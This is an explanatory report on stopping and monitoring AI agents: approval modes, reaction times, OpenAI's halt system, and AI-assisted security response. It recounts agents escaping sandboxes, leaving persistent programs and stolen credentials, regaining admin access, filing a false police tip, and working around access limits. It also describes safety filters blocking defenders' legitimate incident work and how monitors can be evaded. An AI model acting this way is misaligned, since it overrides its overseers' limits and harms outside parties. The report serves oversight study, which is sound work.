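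Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

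The agents in the July 2026 incident ran without automatic review. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This is encouraging because blocking an early action could have prevented later ones. But OpenAI was testing its own product on runs it already knew were part of an attack. It has not published the number of runs, how it chose them or the exact share of actions flagged.

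OpenAI has also not reported how many harmless actions the model would have flagged. That number matters because the agents' assigned task was to exploit software. Blocking every exploit would make the test useless, so a reviewer would have to allow some and could miss a real attack among them.

Review can also miss harmful actions because Codex normally sends an action to review only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. In July the agents reached the internet through a package server they had permission to use, so some of the crucial requests might never have triggered a review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms, warning that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

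Catching most dangerous actions may not be enough against persistent agents. Suppose that the reviewer catches 90% of them and that its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Stopping an agent after three refusals in a row helps a great deal. If an agent makes only dangerous attempts and the reviewer has a 90% chance of refusing each one, the chance that one succeeds before the agent is stopped is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But about 700 agents joined the attack, so roughly 190 of them would still get something through. In practice the reviewer's errors would not be independent, because a reviewer that misses a method once will probably miss it again, and these agents told each other what worked. A test on recorded actions also cannot show how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

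*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) relays a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators, that the AI analysis of the agents' logs was "often missing key details, wrong". Judging one command is easier than explaining millions of words of logs, but an attack can consist of many steps that look harmless individually, and recognising the pattern across them is much closer to log analysis.

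### Which actions justify the wait

Human approval is worth the delay for actions that are infrequent, consequential, hard to reverse and clear to the reviewer. Examples include emailing every customer and deleting a live database, if the deletion request names the database. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on automatic review for all of his own coding but personally checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out.

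The delay is small only if such requests are rare. If an agent asks twice a day and the owner takes 15 minutes to answer each request, the agent waits half an hour a day. With the 553 requests in the earlier sandbox example, it would wait almost six days.

The system that holds the data should enforce the approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction or reach the data by a route that its own software does not check. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to the owner by text message. A text message works only if the agent has no access to the owner's messages.

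Companies can avoid some approvals by making actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay gives an owner two days to notice a deletion, rather than 30 seconds to foresee its effects. The delay also has to fit the owner's working hours. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. A sent email or a stolen file can't be taken back this way, so checks on those actions have to come before the agent acts.

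## How quickly can people stop an agent that is already acting?

OpenAI can now cut off an agent within 35 seconds of deciding to, but the decision can take hours, and companies have taken months to notice some harmful actions. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models kept running for almost two and a half hours after someone acknowledged a top-priority alert about it.

### The four parts of reaction time

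Reaction time is the sum of four intervals. Detection lasts from the agent's first forbidden action until a monitor or a person recognises it, and notification lasts until someone who can respond sees the alert. That person, or someone they call, then has to decide whether to stop the agent. Finally, the stop has to take effect. The agent can keep acting through all four intervals, so shortening one helps little if another is much longer.

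On 20 September, a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool found too little, so it looked for a way out of its isolated environment and found a gap in the network restrictions. According to OpenAI's timeline, as relayed in DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the model got its first answer from an outside chatbot at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34.

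An employee stopped the run by hand after an automatic stop mechanism failed to trigger, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*. The whole response took 164 minutes, of which 15 were spent on detection and notification and 149 passed after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

It is unclear how much of the 149 minutes went into deciding and how much into carrying out the stop. Suppose the decision took 120 minutes and the shutdown 29. The table shows how much time a faster decision or shutdown would have saved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 11 seconds on their busiest day, and the table's last column assumes that pace.

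| Scenario | Deciding | Carrying out | Total reaction time | Actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed split | 120 min | 29 min | 164 min | About 890 |
| Faster shutdown | 120 min | 35 s | 136 min | About 740 |
| Faster decision | 30 min | 29 min | 74 min | About 400 |
| Both | 30 min | 35 s | 46 min | About 250 |

In this example, making the shutdown almost instant saves 28 minutes, while limiting the decision to half an hour saves 90. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert. A faster halt command would have shortened only whatever part of that time they spent on the shutdown.

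### OpenAI's rules since July

Under new rules published in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

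The rules cover all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use involving tools. OpenAI added in its technical report on the July incident that paged responders may end an experiment themselves. The company was also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

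In November OpenAI announced a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system covers every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number when it starts and must present it whenever it requests model output. The software running the model then checks whether the job still has permission. When a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the system cancels that permission and the job gets no further output.

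The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software that runs the models stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one again. OpenAI put the control in that software because it is more uniform than the researchers' jobs, whose code changes constantly. A badly written or compromised job therefore cannot bypass the stop.

Control Room also blocks all output if it fails, so an agent could not escape control by disabling it. This also means that a fault in Control Room can stop all the research that depends on it.

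| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Paging for the most severe alerts at any hour | In use since August |
| Alert within 30 minutes after monitors pick up a concern | A goal |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force since August |
| End of model output within 35 seconds of an order | In use for research |
| Block on all output if Control Room fails | In use for research on the most capable models by November, with other research to follow |
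| Stop orders sent directly by a monitor | Possible by November |
| Automatic stop if nobody answers a page | In development in August |
| Checks at least every 30 minutes during long tasks | In preparation in October |
| Halt with no delay | In development in November |

The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI published the 30-minute pause rule. If the teams received the page at 10:02, they should have paused the run by 10:32, and they missed that deadline by two hours. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the quick detection as a chance to investigate while the run continued. Watching an agent can produce useful evidence, but that is a poor reason to leave it connected to the internet when its earlier actions are already in the logs.

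Even if OpenAI met all of its targets, a stop could take a long time. For training runs of its most capable models, a reviewing model checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The longest reaction within the targets would be:

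30 minutes to the next check + 30 to notify + 30 to decide + 35 seconds to stop ≈ 91 minutes

The halt itself makes up less than 1% of that total. An hour and a half would have been fast enough on 11 July, when the agents took almost four hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control of a host machine. It would have been far too slow at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

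### Pausing by default

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let such a run continue. This changes the outcome only when the evidence is unclear, as it was in June, when the responders had half an hour, incomplete logs and a plausible innocent explanation.

Whether a pause is the right default depends on its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm if the agent continues, and *C* the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile when:

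p × H > C

Suppose that letting an agent continue after an alert would cause $2 million of damage if the alert were real, and pausing it would waste $20,000 of computing time. Staff should pause it if the chance of a real problem is above 1%. If the agent handled a bank's payments and a pause cost $500,000, the chance would have to be above 25% for the same potential damage. Pausing by default suits research runs because no customer depends on them and engineers can usually resume training from a saved copy.

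Frequent false alarms can still make the rule unworkable. If a team received 20 false alerts a week and each led to a two-hour pause, its training run would be stopped for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Researchers would have good reason to push for weaker monitoring, and responders might start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated review meant to filter out false alarms before they reach people. First, simple classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. On sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs before the system alerts anyone. OpenAI sends the training runs of its most capable models straight to the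 second layer.

Adding layers to such a filter reduces false alerts but can also cause it to miss more real cases. Suppose monitors check 100,000 harmless transcripts a day, and three successive layers wrongly pass on 5%, 2% and 5% of what they receive. The first layer passes on 5,000 transcripts and the second 100, so people receive five false alerts a day. But if each layer passes on only 95% of the real cases that reach it, the three together catch about 86%.

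Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not reveal how much of its total computing it monitors. OpenAI has also not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much computing power the monitoring uses in total or how often it interrupts harmless work.

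The on-call responder needs authority to stop the agent without further sign-off. Suppose three managers each have an 80% chance of answering a night-time call within 15 minutes. If all three must agree, the chance of a decision in that time is 0.8³, or 51%. If any one of them can order the stop, the chance is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. OpenAI's rule of paging three teams therefore works best if each team can stop the run alone.

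Restarting agents should take more deliberation than pausing them, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, while a mistaken restart can put the same agents back on the same network, as happened on 7 July. People who understand both the agents' behaviour and the repair should approve a restart, and they can take a day to decide. The researchers who want their results should not make the decision alone.

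A government could also order a stop. Alex Goryachev (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still with a House committee in early September. This power would matter most if a company refused to act. A government order would seldom stop an agent faster than an on-call engineer could, because someone would first have to tell officials about the incident.

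### Would OpenAI's monitors have given enough warning?

OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and it has since tested this by replaying the agents' recorded activity. OpenAI says that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

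OpenAI's timeline supports this account. The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 30 hours after 22:38 on 9 July. According to the technical report, the agents escaped the sandbox twice on 9 July, the second time at night. An alert half an hour after the second escape would fit both figures.

In the same timeline, agents had already reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, almost two days earlier. An alert 30 minutes after that would have given about 76 hours' warning. If "more than 30 hours" is close to the exact figure, either the replay left out the earlier activity or the monitors did not rate it as serious enough to page someone.

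Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the runs, since the responders took less than a fifth of that on 19 July. The claim is therefore sound on timing, provided that staff would have stopped the agents and kept them stopped, which they did not do in June.

A replay also cannot show how many false alarms the same settings would produce on ordinary work, and no outside group has published a check of the result. The September incident is better evidence because the monitors detected new behaviour on a live run, and did so in 12 minutes. But DonanımHaber also reports that OpenAI looked back through its records and found earlier attempts to get network access, some of which its security systems had not properly detected. The monitors are evidently fast when they detect a problem, but the September case alone is weak evidence of how often they miss one.

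### What a halt leaves behind

A halt stops the model from producing further output, but it does not cancel a password the agent has copied, close an account it has created or delete a file it has stored elsewhere. CIOL explains that in Control Room, even the research job around the model may keep running after the job loses its permission. A program the agent wrote and started earlier could therefore keep running after the halt.

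In the July incident, agents left behind many things that could have kept working after the agents were stopped. On 9 July, they obtained access tokens for the package server that were valid for a year. They also put a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would not have stopped that program, and another agent with access to its command channel could have taken it over.

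On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI used a leftover signing key to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because anyone with a signing key can create new credentials. OpenAI also had to replace the key.

Responders therefore have to revoke credentials and isolate machines as well as halt the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six programs the agents were running and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Staff also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster and initially cut off all outgoing network traffic from the research environment.

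Blocking the network before removing the 22 accounts limits what any agent can do with them. If each removal took five minutes, one person would need almost two hours, and an undetected agent could use the remaining accounts in the meantime. Responders also need to copy the logs and files before they rebuild, because these may be the only record of what else the agents took.

Some credentials belong to other organisations, and only their owners can cancel them, as Hugging Face did in July. A halt may also fail to stop other agents. Control Room can stop OpenAI's research jobs, but it cannot control the outside chatbot that the model consulted in September or a copy of stolen data that somebody else has downloaded.

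Finding every copy of a model can take days too, as it did with the July research model. A central register of jobs should make this search much quicker, as long as no job can run outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models that bypass Control Room.

### Actions that nobody noticed

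On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages belonged to a police site that collects information from the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

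*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection therefore took 72 days, and notifying the police took another nine. The police department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although the full interval was closer to three months. Police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

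A halt command would have been useless here, however fast it worked, because an agent can fill in a form in moments and this one had finished before anyone looked. It left a false statement in another organisation's records, which the police could not correct until they knew about it.

The false tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Its models had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted other forms without permission, and got around access limits and fees on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The company judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but the false tip had little impact only because the site treated it as spam.

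Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It intends to keep the suspension until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

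Late detection had already been a problem in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and found incidents dating back to April. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, but the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic has since built a real-time classifier, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids waiting for a human decision but risks ending some harmless tasks. The classifier would not necessarily have caught the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a form is ordinary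 there.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI has also stopped whole categories of work, including runs that had shown no sign of trouble. These pauses are much slower than a halt, but they give engineers time to fix a weakness that many runs share.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in response to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's risk framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while engineers strengthened the research environment and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

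After the July incident, OpenAI also paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work in stages, reviewing each type separately and moving what it approved to better-isolated systems, starting with safety research. Many Astra runs were still waiting to resume in mid-August.

In September, after the model contacted the outside chatbot, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and large-scale tool use for its most powerful models. Srugim reports that the company would resume only after closing the gap and having testers attack the repaired system. Engineers restricted the affected network service to a short list of approved destinations and added blocks in two separate places, either of which should be enough to prevent the same escape. They also abandoned the affected training run instead of resuming it.

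Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most capable models with no live internet access and continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

During the August pause, OpenAI hardened its research environment and tested it by attacking it, but the September gap remained. Engineers can miss a weakness even when a pause gives them time to look for one. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August detected the escape within minutes, but staff were slow to stop the run.

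## Should defenders let AI respond to attacks without waiting for a person?

Defenders should let AI act alone when the action is narrow and easy to undo, such as ending one user's session, and should leave anything that could stop the business to a person. In some tests, AI sorts alerts about as well as analysts. But when researchers let models contain a simulated attack, the models often cut off harmless targets along with the attacker.

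A security team can automate three jobs: sorting alerts, investigating what happened, and containing the attack, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Mistakes in sorting can hide an attack, and mistakes in investigating can mislead whoever reads the report, but only containment can directly interrupt the business.

### Hugging Face's experience

Hugging Face used AI to sort signals and investigate during the July 2026 intrusion. A language model helped pick out the signals that revealed the attack, although nobody acted on them in time. Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the intrusion, but Hugging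 Face's disclosure describes no automatic containment.

The team first tried leading models hosted on AI companies' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which had to include real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face didn't name the providers. At least one AI company had accepted such refusals for the sake of safety. The Stack quotes a 30 June statement from Anthropic that it had deliberately set its filters to trigger on some requests that were probably harmless.

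The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier, the model helped decipher most of the intruders' encrypted commands. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. US companies may not always have that option, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

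Providers have since widened access for defenders, who still have to apply for it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) had described a programme for vetted defenders two months before the attack. The security chief Diana Kelley's complaint in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters, was therefore too broad. However, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the incident, according to The Record.

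Anthropic also had a programme, but it left out Fable 5, its newest model at the time, as the security company PromptArmor pointed out. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a security firm had gained access to Anthropic's most advanced models by mid-August. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and by default it approves only work on an organisation's own systems. Both conditions could cause trouble during an incident, because the retained data might include stolen passwords and an outside forensic firm would probably need separate approval to help a client.

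### Sorting alerts

How well AI sorts alerts depends heavily on how designers organise its work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or escalating it to an analyst. All ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

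Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often dismissed an alert because a search had found nothing, even when they had searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

A sixth design used separate agents to propose, challenge and judge each decision. It missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones (1.2%). Each alert took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. On a sample of 300 alerts, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B was as accurate as GPT-4.1, so a company could probably sort alerts this way on its own machines.

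These results are weak evidence about the later stages of an attack, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of websites. The sixth design missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable estimate, but an intruder with higher privileges needs a far more urgent response than a scan.

Amazon reports similar accuracy for its own agent, which *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested on 794 simulated cases based on real incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases (27%). Amazon estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 20% to 30% of harmless alerts, but those estimates come from everyday operations rather than the same cases. The agent did worst on harmless alerts about suspected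 malicious files, wrongly flagging more than half of them. That would be a serious problem if each error cut a machine off from the network.

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees had reported. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. Microsoft was testing its own product, but random assignment makes the trial better evidence than most vendors' figures. Elastic, which also sells security software, advertises a cut in its triage time from 30 minutes to under three.

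### Investigating

AI agents still miss much of what happened in an attack. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 cases with varying amounts of log data. On average, the agents found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could prove. The records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%, so they had often found the proof without citing it. Amazon's agent found only 41.9% of the facts that required investigation beyond the original alert.

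*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 25 incidents and 135 alerts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly outperformed earlier models, especially on complex tasks, and the best models are now well ahead of both.

In a field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent for a university's security centre and observed how analysts used it. The agent could search the centre's systems but not change them, so a failed investigation wasted only time. Six analysts used it on 108 real tickets. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, a figure based partly on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

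The analysts reused the agent's text on 91% of the tickets, but on 34 of them they deleted the action it recommended, and they never added a stronger one. Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. For example, the agent was unsure about 15 alerts involving a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, while the analysts knew that students often used it. The study didn't check whether the analysts were right. Still, an agent allowed to act on its own recommendations would have gone further than its users wanted on almost a third of the tickets.

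### Acting

The main argument for automatic action is that people often can't decide in time. The fastest criminals reach a second machine in less time than an on-call engineer needs to wake up and read an alert. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen of the security company Permiso says companies hesitate because employees worry they'll be fired if they take down the chief executive's email. He thinks companies should accept more disruption to respond faster. Like most of the people CRN interviewed, Nguyen works for a company that would benefit from more automation.

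Automatic action would not necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because a rule that waited for a high-severity alert would not have fired.

The clearest evidence for caution comes from *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), which tested four models on 40 simulated attacks each. The models could isolate machines, block web domains and reset user accounts. Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat, but it often cut off something harmless too.

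| Model | Attacks in which it took any containment action | Attacks with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes, but it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 attacks and acted late in the other 25. GPT-5.2 always acted, usually before the attacker moved to another machine. The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions.

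The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made the models more likely to use them. Barnes also had no human results for comparison, and newer models may show more restraint. The experiment does show that a model can interpret an attack correctly and still do unnecessary damage while stopping it.

Attackers can also manipulate the evidence, because an agent has to read suspicious emails and logs that an attacker may have partly written. Barnes planted misleading instructions in this material. The most effective kind, written to fit the situation, influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An attacker could use this method to make a company disconnect its own systems.

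Software can also repeat one mistake quickly. An analyst who misjudges a harmless update might isolate two or three machines before a colleague objects, while an automatic rule could isolate every machine that installs the update. A limit on how many machines an automatic action can affect would reduce the damage. CrowdStrike's faulty file was released without such a limit.

### How a pre-authorised response works

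A pre-authorised response works like a pre-approved emergency change, except that software determines whether the case fits and then acts immediately. The table shows an invented example for a stolen password.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An account logs in from a new country and downloads 1,000 files within ten minutes |
| Confidence threshold | At least 95% of past alerts with a similar score were real |
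| Permitted action | End the account's sessions and block new logins |
| Limit on scale | Five ordinary accounts an hour, and no administrators |
| Time limit | The block ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it |
| Undo | One command restores access |
| Human review | The software pages an analyst, who records whether the action was right |

The confidence threshold should come from past results, because a model's own confidence can be misleading. Tsegai and colleagues describe an agent that was 95% confident that a series of ordinary email logins was an attack. A second agent challenged the conclusion and a third overturned it.

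If nobody reviews the case before the time limit, a wrongly blocked employee regains access, but so does a real attacker. The software should therefore page someone well before the block ends, and a company with no weekend staff needs a longer limit.

Several research designs prevent the model from carrying out actions directly. In *PocketAgents* (2026), AI agents investigate and write structured reports, and fixed rules determine which of the actions they request may run. Such rules can stop an agent from disconnecting a whole network, but if they allow it to isolate any laptop, an attacker can still plant a message that leads it to isolate the wrong one.

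*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) divides actions into three levels. The software gathers information freely, and it takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second check. A person must approve anything irreversible or highly disruptive, including disconnecting a machine. The system prepares a script to undo each action and tests the action on a simulated copy of the network, for example to avoid cutting off a server that every other machine needs. Staff can switch off the automation in under a minute. But the paper is inconsistent about the middle level, because other passages require a person's approval for every change.

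The system takes a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation. The abstract includes human approval in that time, but the detailed breakdown ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. If the analyst took ten minutes to respond, the whole process would take about 95 times as long. The tests measured detection and speed, but not whether the containment worked.

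### Wrongful isolations against prevented spread

A low false-positive rate can still produce many wrongful isolations, because harmless alerts far outnumber real attacks. Suppose a company gets 1,000 harmless alerts a day about its laptops and has one real intrusion a month. Each wrongful isolation costs $200 in lost work. A person takes two hours to respond to a real intrusion, and the intruder takes over another laptop every half hour, each costing the company $30,000. Isolating the first laptop immediately would protect four others and avoid losses of $120,000 a month, or $4,000 a day.

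The table compares three rules. Two use the error rates from the alert-sorting tests, and the third is a hypothetical narrow rule that catches only half the intrusions.

| Error rates | Wrongful isolations a day | Their cost a day | Laptops saved a month | Their value a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent, from Begimher and colleagues | 266 | $53,000 | 3.9 | $3,900 |
| The sixth design, from Tsegai and colleagues | 12 | $2,300 | 3.9 | $3,900 |
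| Narrow rule: 0.1% false positives, half of intrusions caught | 1 | $200 | 2 | $2,000 |

The first rule would lose the company about $49,000 a day. The narrow rule gains slightly more than the sixth design ($1,800 versus about $1,500), even though it misses every other intrusion. A company should measure its own error rates before relying on such a calculation. Amazon's harmless cases were built to look suspicious, while many in the other test were routine logins.

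The best rule also depends on the time of day. If nobody can respond for eight hours at night, immediate isolation saves 16 laptops instead of four. The sixth design then gains about $13,000 a day, while the narrow rule gains less than $8,000. Isolating an unused laptop also costs less. A company could therefore let its software act on weaker evidence at night and ask a person more often during office hours.

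If wrongly isolating an important server cost $20,000 each time, however, the company would lose $18,000 a day even with the narrow rule. A person should decide whether to isolate such a server unless the company has a much more accurate trigger or a spare server ready to take over.

### Which actions both sides would automate

Supporters of automation and more cautious researchers agree that software could take a few actions without waiting for a person. Gonen Fink of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CRN that companies could fully automate their response to known threats and leave completely new ones to people. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would automate steps that staff can easily reverse. Quarantining a known malicious email or ending a session that uses a stolen password meets both conditions. If the software is wrong, an analyst releases the email or the employee logs in again.

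Defenders can also reasonably let the software temporarily suspend ordinary users' accounts, up to a set number. Suspending a credential is safer than deleting it, because staff can restore it if an important program turns out to depend on it. Nguyen argues that problems with identities and access need a faster fix than a normal ticket allows.

Isolating a single laptop is more contentious. Staff can reconnect it in minutes, but by then its owner has lost hours of work. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require approval before disconnecting any machine. Almost nobody proposes letting a model wipe a machine or shut down part of a network on its own. Tsegai and colleagues, whose system made the fewest sorting errors, still recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

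A company can test a new rule by having the software record what it would have done without acting. If the software makes no mistakes on 300 harmless alerts, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 1,000 harmless alerts a day, that could still mean up to ten wrongful isolations a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 alerts without a mistake, or three days of monitoring. Real intrusions are too rare to measure how often the software would miss them this way, so the company also has to replay past attacks or stage new ones.
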